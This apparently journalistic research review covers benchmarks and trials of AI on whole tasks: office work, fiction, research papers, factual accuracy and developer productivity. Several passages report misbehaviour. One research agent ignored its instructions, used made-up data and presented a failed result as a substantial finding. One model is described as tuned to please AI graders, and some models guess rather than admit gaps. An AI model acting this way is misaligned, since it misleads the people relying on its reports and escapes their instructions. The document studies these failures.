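Comparisons of newer models mostly use a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which an AI judge compares models with each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored 1861 on the second edition, over 100 points ahead of Fable 5. These scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how either compares with a professional, because the test contains no human work. Relying heavily on the size of the lead would also be unwise, given what happened with the automated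 judge of freelance projects. OpenAI's own automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

OpenAI's figures also show how much of the time saved goes on checking. Suppose a person lets the model try once, reviews the work, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. If the model takes time *M*, the review takes *R*, the person would need *H*, and the model succeeds with probability *w*, the expected time is

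$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

On the public tasks, a person needed 404 minutes on average and a review took 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the person, but its success rate was 39%. The expected time was therefore about 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12 times. With GPT-5.5's success rate of 84.9% and everything else unchanged, the speed-up would be about 2.3 times. Even a model that never failed would raise it only to 3.6 times unless the reviews got shorter. The formula ignores the time people spend reviewing each other's work.

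### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

GPT-5.5 matched or beat a professional on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but on 6.25% of freelance projects. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the tests and how the researchers ran them.

The two scores probably differ mainly because the tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval is mostly research and writing, usually delivered as documents, spreadsheets or slides. General models have been trained far more on these than on the 3D models and animation in the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index also excludes content writing, where models were already strong. If its designers had kept every category, the two scores would be closer.

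Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* emphasises a different reason, which is that GDPval describes its tasks in detail while real freelance briefs leave things out. There is good evidence that missing detail matters. When OpenAI cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length on average, removing hints such as where to find a number, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. But missing detail can't explain most of the gap, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to complete the project.

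Length looks like an even weaker explanation, because longer freelance projects were no harder for the models than shorter ones. Freelance projects do take about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, and GDPval scores fall as tasks get longer.

The marking differs too. GDPval's experts often disagreed, and random disagreement pulls any score towards 50%. When OpenAI asked other experts to review tasks GPT-5 had lost, they thought the model's work was better in 23% of cases. They most often called the losing work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, while about 3% would have been catastrophic in real use. The Remote Labor Index researchers rechecked every success but only a sample of the failures, so their corrections were more likely to lower the score than to raise it.

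Some of the rise in GDPval scores may also reflect small fixes. A general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files, along with a few scaffold changes, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Before that, more than half of its PDFs contained black squares, and it looked at its finished work only 15% of the time. Hindsight also helps a little. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public tasks ask for work such as a market analysis for a period that has since passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

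APEX-Agents, from the AI training company Mercor, also focuses on office work but gives agents a messier working environment. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and each takes an expert about two hours. In one task, an agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The folder it searches also contains files about another client and privacy laws from outside Europe.

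The best score in February 2026 was 30%, from Opus 4.6, when the top GDPval score was 74%. Short, text-based tasks can therefore still be hard when the agent has to find the right files. But Mercor's reviewers also used AI to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham suspect that an awkward set of 79 tools held the models back. We can't tell how much of the lower score comes from having to find the files.

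### What a very high score would mean

Brand and Burnham argue that even near-perfect scores on all three tests would not mean that AI had automated the professions involved. In each test, an agent gets one fixed set of instructions and submits its work once. An employee usually has to find out what the boss wants, ask questions and respond to comments. The tasks also leave out the company's policies, its strategy and whatever else is going on that week. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score highly to change jobs roughly as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

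This argument is strong for employees such as the finance manager at Georgetown, who spends much of her time on things these tests leave out. It is weaker for freelancers, whose work often does consist of a brief and a deliverable. If AI could complete 90% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index at a low price, many animators and illustrators could lose most of their income, even though AI still couldn't manage a client or run a studio.

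The tests also cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* looked at 29 benchmarks and found that only 208 of 923 American occupations had a task with at least five test questions. Coverage is especially low in healthcare, at 12 of 89 occupations.

Epoch has since tested models on tasks closer to its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch marked the results by the standards it expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

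Both models are newer than the one that scored 84.9% on GDPval, which fits Brand and Burnham's prediction that strong results on self-contained tasks would overstate how much of a real job AI can do. The scores aren't directly comparable, though, because 65% is the share of Epoch's marking criteria that the models met.

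## Studies of AI writing from brief to finished text

Epoch's researchers asked models to draft short research articles. This task requires a writer to find something to say, do the research, choose a structure, write a draft, revise it and check the facts. In most studies of AI prose, researchers do the early stages for the model and test only the draft. A model can therefore do very well in a blind comparison and still be little use to an editor who needs a writer to find the story.

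### Short passages

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with 28 writers trained at leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 famous authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions on what each passage should contain. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also *fine-tuned* ChatGPT (trained it further) on the author's complete works.

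The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between pairs of passages without knowing which one AI had written. The writers never judged their own work. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that readers preferred the AI passages, and one below 1 means that they preferred the human ones.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
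| Writers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Writers, quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers, quality of the writing | 1.82 | 5.42 |

These numbers look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers choose the AI passage a share *q* of the time, the odds ratio is

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2$$

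A ratio of 5.42 therefore means that general readers chose the AI passage about 70% of the time, and 1.87 means that the writers chose it about 58% of the time. When the writers judged the quality of prompted AI, they chose the AI passage 27% of the time by the same formula. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) put that figure at 17% in a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* Either way, the writers clearly rejected prose that models produced from instructions and examples alone, but slightly preferred prose from a model trained on the author's books.

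The contest suited the fine-tuned model. Most novelists don't work by writing 450-word imitations of another author, such as Han Kang, and the instructions already specified the events of the passage. But the models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better when prompted than those tested.

General readers mostly explained their choices by a passage's clarity and flow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and the purpose of particular images. General readers also hardly agreed with one another about the quality of prompted passages. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the writers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

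A New York Times quiz in March 2026 also found a small preference for AI. More than 86,000 people read five pairs of short passages, and 54% preferred the AI versions, according to SmarterX, which concluded that the gap between AI and human writing had closed. Five pairs can't support that conclusion, however many people take the quiz, because they all judge the same five AI passages. As the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out, Claude also chose the human passages for the quiz. It then wrote its own version of each, so a human author had already worked out what to write.

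Many short texts at work need no distinctive voice. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes an experiment in which eight spine surgeons could not tell AI-written personal statements from human ones. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI's answers to newspaper readers' mental-health questions from an expert's. These experiments tested whether people could recognise AI text, which is a lower bar than whether the text was good, because AI and human statements may be hard to tell apart when both are dull. But passing as human writing may be enough for a document that only has to be competent and conventional.

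### Longer stories

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared stories of about 4,500 words, which, unlike 450-word passages, need a plot. The researchers took 10,272 stories from published anthologies, had a model infer the premise of each, and had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each write a story from every premise. A model then described all 61,608 stories by 304 features, such as how often the story jumps in time and whether the narrator comments on its themes.

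A classifier using only features of plot, character and structure separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. After the researchers edited the AI stories for style, the score was still 93.9. The AI stories tended to over-explain their themes and keep to a single tidy plot, while the human ones had more flashbacks and left their heroes' choices more morally ambiguous. The AI stories also differed by model. GPT's stories often used gossip to move the plot along, and events in Claude's stories hardly escalated.

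AI writing can be recognisable without being bad, and the comparison slightly favoured the human stories because an editor had chosen each one for a book. But writers have made similar complaints for years. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool developed with writers, lists clichés, repetition, predictable and moralising endings, and a lack of subtext, though it says newer models seem to be improving.

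AI's tidy plots don't make its stories more coherent than human ones. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports experiments in which human stories were harder to predict word by word but scored higher on a combined measure of coherence, which included factors such as how long characters stay in the story.

In a novel, later chapters also have to be consistent with earlier ones. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) addressed this with a scaffold that tracks the state of the story as the model writes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, neither consistency nor writing quality fell noticeably between 10,000 and 100,000 words. Both were measured by benchmark scores, which are decent evidence that details such as a character's eye colour will stay the same, but much weaker evidence that anybody would want to finish the book.

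Researchers rarely test whether readers would finish an AI-written novel, because reading novels takes so long. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) had people rate ten AI-written books, one from each of ten models. The books averaged 49,000 words, but raters saw only five passages from each, too little to tell whether a book's ending follows from its beginning. They gave the books more than four out of five for coherence and fluency, though agreement between raters was only 0.17.

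Russell and colleagues report that a detector flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette pulled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, over claims that AI had generated about 78% of it. If the claims are right, a major publisher accepted a novel whose prose was largely AI-written, but we can't tell how much a person steered the AI, chose among its outputs and rewrote them.

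### Advice and argument

An argument can fail because it leaves out the deciding consideration, even if every sentence in it is sound. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six models for this with 413 open-ended questions about European business decisions, and human experts spent more than 4,000 hours evaluating the answers. An answer solved the question if it covered 60% of the points on a checklist and scored at least three out of five for quality. The best models solved about half the questions, while human experts solved over 90%.

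Claude Fable 5 covered 61.9% of the checklist on average, almost exactly the pass mark, so a modest improvement could raise its solve rate a lot, as with the near misses in freelance projects. For now, its typical answer omits nearly two in five of the points that experts wanted. An executive who already knows the subject can add them, but one who asked in order to learn about it won't notice that they are missing.

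Here too, people had supplied the questions. It is harder to test whether AI can find a question worth answering, because an idea can look original and then fail in practice. So *IdeaTaste* (2026), a blind comparison of AI research proposals with real papers, has reviewers rate how feasible each idea is and how likely it is to succeed. A more demanding test is to let AI do the research and write the paper.

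### Research papers written by AI

In 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed in advance. The same year ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from Intology, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

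Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* why acceptances like these are weak evidence. One reason is that reviewers often disagree. When two committees at the NeurIPS conference judged the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in.

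*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an estimate of $15 for each AI Scientist paper. If a weak paper has a 5% chance of being accepted by luck, generating 20 of them would cost $300, and submitting them all would give a 64% chance of at least one acceptance.

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required AI to be the first author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored the other 253. They were based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025). Human experts then read the best 79, and the committee accepted 48. Most of the accepted papers had human help. *The Denario project* (2025), whose system wrote one of them, reports that only five were entirely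 AI-generated.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a stricter test in 2026. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use per paper, extra computing power for experiments and web access. The human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then marked the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

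| Criterion | First paper | Second paper | Main comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 | Poorly justified data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Dense prose that made it hard to see what mattered |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Too little gained over earlier work |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | New datasets and some new methods, largely based on earlier work |
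| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 | Clear rejections |

The agent understood the questions, proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, and did all the engineering without help. Its judgement about evidence was much worse. It tested its ideas on small datasets that it had assembled by hand or made up, found that the ideas didn't work, and presented this as a substantial finding. It also engaged only shallowly with earlier research.

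The agent was even worse at revision. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviews contained many criticisms that the human authors later made too, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the study, as it needed to. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's length limit.

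Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew that AI had written them, which tends to lower people's opinion of a text. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped to run the study, were already sceptical about AI's ability to do open-ended work. Still, the papers scored one and two out of six, which is low enough that bias probably doesn't explain the whole result. The team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and found nearly all the same failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

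These research questions had no exact criteria for what counted as an answer, unlike the open mathematics problems that models have solved. The agents had to decide for themselves when they had done enough, and their standards were too low.

### Guessing at facts

The 2023 CNET and Columbus Dispatch articles are a reminder that a finished article also has to be accurate. When a model lacks a fact, it can flag the gap, look the fact up or guess, and a guess in fluent prose looks just like a fact.

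Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test for this, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. A model may decline to answer. Their employer, Artificial Analysis, calls the following figure the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" is clearer:

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly right answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

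In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The rate leaves out everything a model gets right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. We used that score to calculate Opus 5.5's right answers and Fable 5.2's guessing rate in this table. All figures are rounded.

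| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Argon but also gives about six times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on who reads the draft. An editor can see and fill a gap in Argon's draft, but has to check every date in Fable's to find the wrong one. If an article makes 40 factual claims and the model lacks the facts for two of them, a guessing rate of 50% will produce one false claim per article on average. At a rate of 4%, about one article in 12 will contain a false claim.

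The real error rate could be lower, because the test measures recall and a model writing an article can usually search. Rates also vary widely between tests. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. Artificial Analysis measured about 50% for the same model, so a low advertised rate does not justify skipping fact-checking.

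### Why some stages go badly

A common explanation is that developers train models on average preferences. If the people who rate models' answers resemble the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, training will reward clear, smooth prose that most readers mildly like and writers find flat. The split between general readers and professional writers fits this explanation well but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't vary who had rated the training data. Researchers could test the explanation by training one copy of a model on general readers' choices and another on professional writers' choices, then seeing which copy the writers prefer.

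Another explanation is that models' outputs are too much alike. In StoryScope, stories by the five AI models clustered together, while human stories varied more. On average, the human stories also used rarer combinations of narrative choices, though these may look rare partly because AI wrote five of every six stories in the collection. Reviews of scientific papers show the same pattern. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals, found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers.

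Asking a model for many drafts and picking the best is less likely to produce good writing when the drafts are alike. If a model offers the same plot five times with the names changed, an editor gains nothing by choosing among them.

Weak self-criticism is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. The AI reviewers of journal papers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, often because they didn't know a subfield's conventions or lost track of a long paper. But their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported than that reviewer's. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge that compared pairs of AI research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58%. That study used only ten pairs, so the AI judge's agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

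Models have trouble judging their own work. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had frontier models and medical specialists judge the same answers to clinicians' questions, with the sources hidden. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings were, on average, slightly opposed to the specialists'. A model with this bias might stop revising too early. With the research papers, though, the problem was that the agent was unable to act on the accurate criticism it had.

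The broadest explanation is that there is no easy way to check whether writing is good. To train on writing as much as it can on coding, a model needs an automatic judge, and automatic judges are biased. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews evidence that GPT-4 gives higher marks to more predictable text and that AI essay graders tend to favour AI-written essays. In EuroExec, Fable 5's answers averaged 4.54 out of five from an AI judge and 4.14 from human experts.

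A model trained against such a judge would learn to write predictably, although good human stories are harder to predict. Something similar may already be happening. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as brilliant at very hard problems, poor at working out what the user wants, and very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one reviewer's impression, based partly on users' reactions. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also acknowledged at the launch that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

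### Is the limit only in the tuning?

Optimists reply that models can already write well, but that developers' tuning and users' prompts fail to bring this out. The evidence for this is very good for short passages. Experts rejected ChatGPT's writing before fine-tuning but slightly preferred it afterward, and readers as a whole preferred the quality of the AI's writing for 28 of the 30 authors. The median cost of fine-tuning was $81 per author. A leading detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Further training could evidently remove much of what the experts disliked.

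Developers also seem able to adjust how often their models guess, since the rate has both risen and fallen sharply between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, although the model's knowledge grew only modestly, and then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's rate rose from 36% for Opus 4.7 (as reported by The Decoder) to 50% for Opus 5.5. Google's fell from 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4% for Argon, then rose to 11% for Carbon. Artificial Analysis revised the test in October, but GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on both versions, so the revision probably explains little of the variation.

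The reply is much weaker for structure. Editing the AI stories for style left their plots just as recognisable, and it is unclear whether fine-tuning on an author's books changes how a model builds a plot. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on complete stories and giving expert readers 5,000 words at a time. Wan and Chen's scaffold suggests that better software can at least keep a long plot consistent.

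The evidence so far suggests that AI agents can't yet take a research paper from brief to finished text. Kirgis and colleagues told agents to use their remaining budgets, spend a set amount of time exploring and keep within a strict length, and the agents ignored all these instructions. Agents using a different model and scaffold made nearly the same mistakes. More training on long projects could still fix this, but developers would then be adding an ability, which is slower and less certain than drawing out one the models already have.

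Even where fine-tuning works, it may not be available. A newspaper could fine-tune a model on its archive, and a well-known novelist could use their own novels, but a new magazine that wants its own voice has no past writing to train on.

### Is writing improving as fast as coding?

General AI models will probably not improve fast enough to take on whole pieces of work and whole roles, but nobody has properly measured how their progress in writing differs from their progress in software. There is no doubling time for prose comparable to METR's figure for software, because Chakrabarty and colleagues tested one generation of models and other studies used different texts, judges and questions.

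Recent releases don't show a steady trend in presentation either. On a test of long office projects that end in memos, spreadsheets or slides, GPT-6 Astra's analysis was better than its predecessor's but its presentation was worse. Gemini 4 Carbon improved on Argon in both, with the larger gain in presentation. It gained 293 points for presentation, enough to win about 84% of comparisons between the two models, and 120 points for analysis, enough to win about two-thirds. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than the previous version on a test of answering questions about code, because it left out key facts more often.

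Researchers could measure progress in writing by repeating the comparison with each new model, using the same instructions, human texts and panel of expert readers, but this would require a lot of reading. Distinguishing a model that experts choose 27% of the time from one they choose 37% of the time takes about 340 comparisons per model. At 250 words a minute, that is about 20 hours of reading per model for 450-word passages and 230 hours for 5,000-word stories. For 100,000-word novels, it is about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

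A magazine could get a cheaper measure from work its editors already do. It could give models the same briefs it gives freelancers, and nothing else, then record how many minutes an editor needs to make each draft publishable and how often the editor gives up. The minutes would include checking facts, rebuilding the structure and thinking of a better idea. Blind comparisons of finished passages leave out that last task.

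## Evidence from researchers and developers using AI at work

METR has run two experiments that timed programmers on real tasks from their own projects, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. The recorded time includes instructing the AI and fixing its work, which benchmarks leave out. A person stays in charge throughout, so the experiments can't show directly whether AI could do the job alone. But an AI that could do the whole task would save nearly all of the person's time, so a small saving suggests that AI is still far from doing so.

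### A trial in which AI slowed people down

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers completed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each.

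The developers first listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did the researchers toss a simulated coin for each task. When the coin allowed AI, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI is

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

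so −50% would mean that AI halves the time. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes two hours without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 min |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 min |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% | 96 min |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 min |

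The confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The true slowdown might therefore have been tiny, but a speed-up as large as everybody expected was very unlikely.

Earlier trials had mostly found large gains. In one, developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI, but the models' training data probably included many similar programs. Trials in real workplaces found increases of 14–51% in measures such as lines of code. Becker and colleagues point out that such measures can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or people may split one change into several. Fixing the list of tasks before the coin toss avoids this problem.

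The researchers looked into 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many were specific to the setting. These developers knew their code extremely well, the projects had very high standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. A newcomer to the same code might well have gained from AI.

The result is out of date because it covers models with a time horizon of about an hour at best. But the developers were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, even though they had just done the work with and without it. Their mistake remains relevant because companies still commonly measure the effect of AI by surveying staff.

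### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both intervals include no effect.

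METR believes the real gain was probably larger, because many developers depended on AI too much to give it up for the trial. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had withheld some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

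Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 4% on seven of them and by 90% on the other three. AI saves about 30% overall, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of 4%. METR thinks the trial missed only a minority of developers and tasks in this way, which limits the error. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for judging how much work people can hand over to it.

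METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have kept some developers away. Measuring time had become harder as well. If an agent works for 40 minutes while the developer does something else, it isn't obvious whether the task took 40 minutes or the five minutes the developer spent on it.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI sped developers up by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks where they had predicted a substantial gain. The highest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25%. Developers could evidently tell to some extent which tasks suited AI, so the tasks they held back from METR's experiment were probably among those that suited it best.

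METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as causing "material acceleration". That is probably true, but the evidence comes more from what developers told METR than from measured times. The best timing evidence comes from ten developers who had also taken part when AI was slowing developers down. They now seemed to work faster with it, although their pay and tasks had changed too.

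METR is considering several new study designs, each with drawbacks. It could randomly assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, which would stop developers from choosing tasks knowing that chance will decide whether they can use AI on each one. But even more developers would refuse to join, and comparing a few dozen people is less precise than comparing 800 tasks. Giving everyone the same tasks would also prevent this selection, but developers would no longer be doing their own work. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

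### What OpenAI counts as success

AI developers can study how their own staff use models without asking anyone to stop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) analysed sessions in which the company's researchers used coding agents. Another AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its own estimate of how long a person would need. It excluded tasks whose outcome was unknown or uncertain.

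Those exclusions make the figures more trustworthy, but they also favour tasks whose results can be checked. A program crash leaves a clear record, but the session record may not show that an experiment the agent suggested wasted a month.

OpenAI published the second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November, with an updated method. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

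"Without human intervention" is a strict condition. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If a researcher spends two minutes pointing an agent to the right file and the agent then does six hours' worth of work, the researcher has saved most of a day, but the task doesn't count as an unaided success. The November figures therefore understate how useful agents are as assistants. They are a better measure of whether agents can complete tasks unaided, which the agents fail to do on about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a day.

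In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with the success rates because the definition includes human direction. Human interns also need correcting, although they usually remember corrections from one week to the next.

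Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models for users. The low rate for coding is surprising if we expect models to be good at code because tests can check it. One likely reason is that code for serving models has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, much like the code in METR's first trial. Monitoring a training run mostly requires patience and knowing what problems look like.

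### Better agents or different tasks?

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do. OpenAI warns that its success rates may have risen partly because of these changes.

If researchers delegated only the two types of work above and the agents never improved, the average success rate would rise from 25% to 46% only if the tasks went from all serving code to 39% monitoring. That is a big change for seven months, so better agents probably explain a good part of the rise. But the September report did find a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs, so the effect isn't just hypothetical.

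Researchers' choice of tasks can also hide progress. The same report found that they were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often, which would lower the success rate even as the agents got better. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could separate the agents' improvement from the change in tasks by giving its October agents a sample of the tasks researchers delegated in March.

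Researchers' use of agents is even harder to interpret. In mid-August the median researcher's daily use was worth just over $600 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October it was worth $2,400, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. EconoTimes attributes part of the increase to a move to more expensive models.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports that agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Time an agent spends stuck counts as much toward this total as time it spends making progress, so the figure doesn't show that each researcher had the help of almost six colleagues.

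### What researchers say, and what they still decide

OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement, but in a survey of 101 people, the median answer was that having the best agents for three months would be worth losing 40% of the team's staff. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

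That is a large gain, but METR's first trial is a good reason not to take it literally. The question was hypothetical, and a team might expect to lose its least useful members first.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared projects in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this increase, METR's Thomas Kwa concludes in a research note (Kwa, 2026) that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, although others at METR disagree.

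A simple economic model shows how such a conclusion can follow. If coding accounts for a share *a* of research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by

$$8^a$$

Output doubles if *a* is one third and rises 2.8-fold if *a* is one half. But Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and Becker and colleagues had warned that AI can write longer code that does no more. If half of the new code were padding, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and output would rise only 1.6-fold when *a* is one third. Because AI makes code easier to produce, people may also program things that nobody would have bothered with before, and these are worth less on average.

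Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate gives more weight to tasks that take people longer. It should be treated with caution because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and some models strongly favour their own work. It also doesn't measure how much of the work Claude could do unsupervised.

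People still make the most important decisions. OpenAI says its researchers and leaders set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that output. That could be because agents plan badly or because researchers don't ask them to plan. The fraction also measures the amount of text, and a plan that changes a year's work may take only a page. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

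Agents have taken over part of some people's jobs. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours and worked on improving its systems instead. It seems realistic that a role can change this way, with people spending less time answering well-defined questions and more time on other work.

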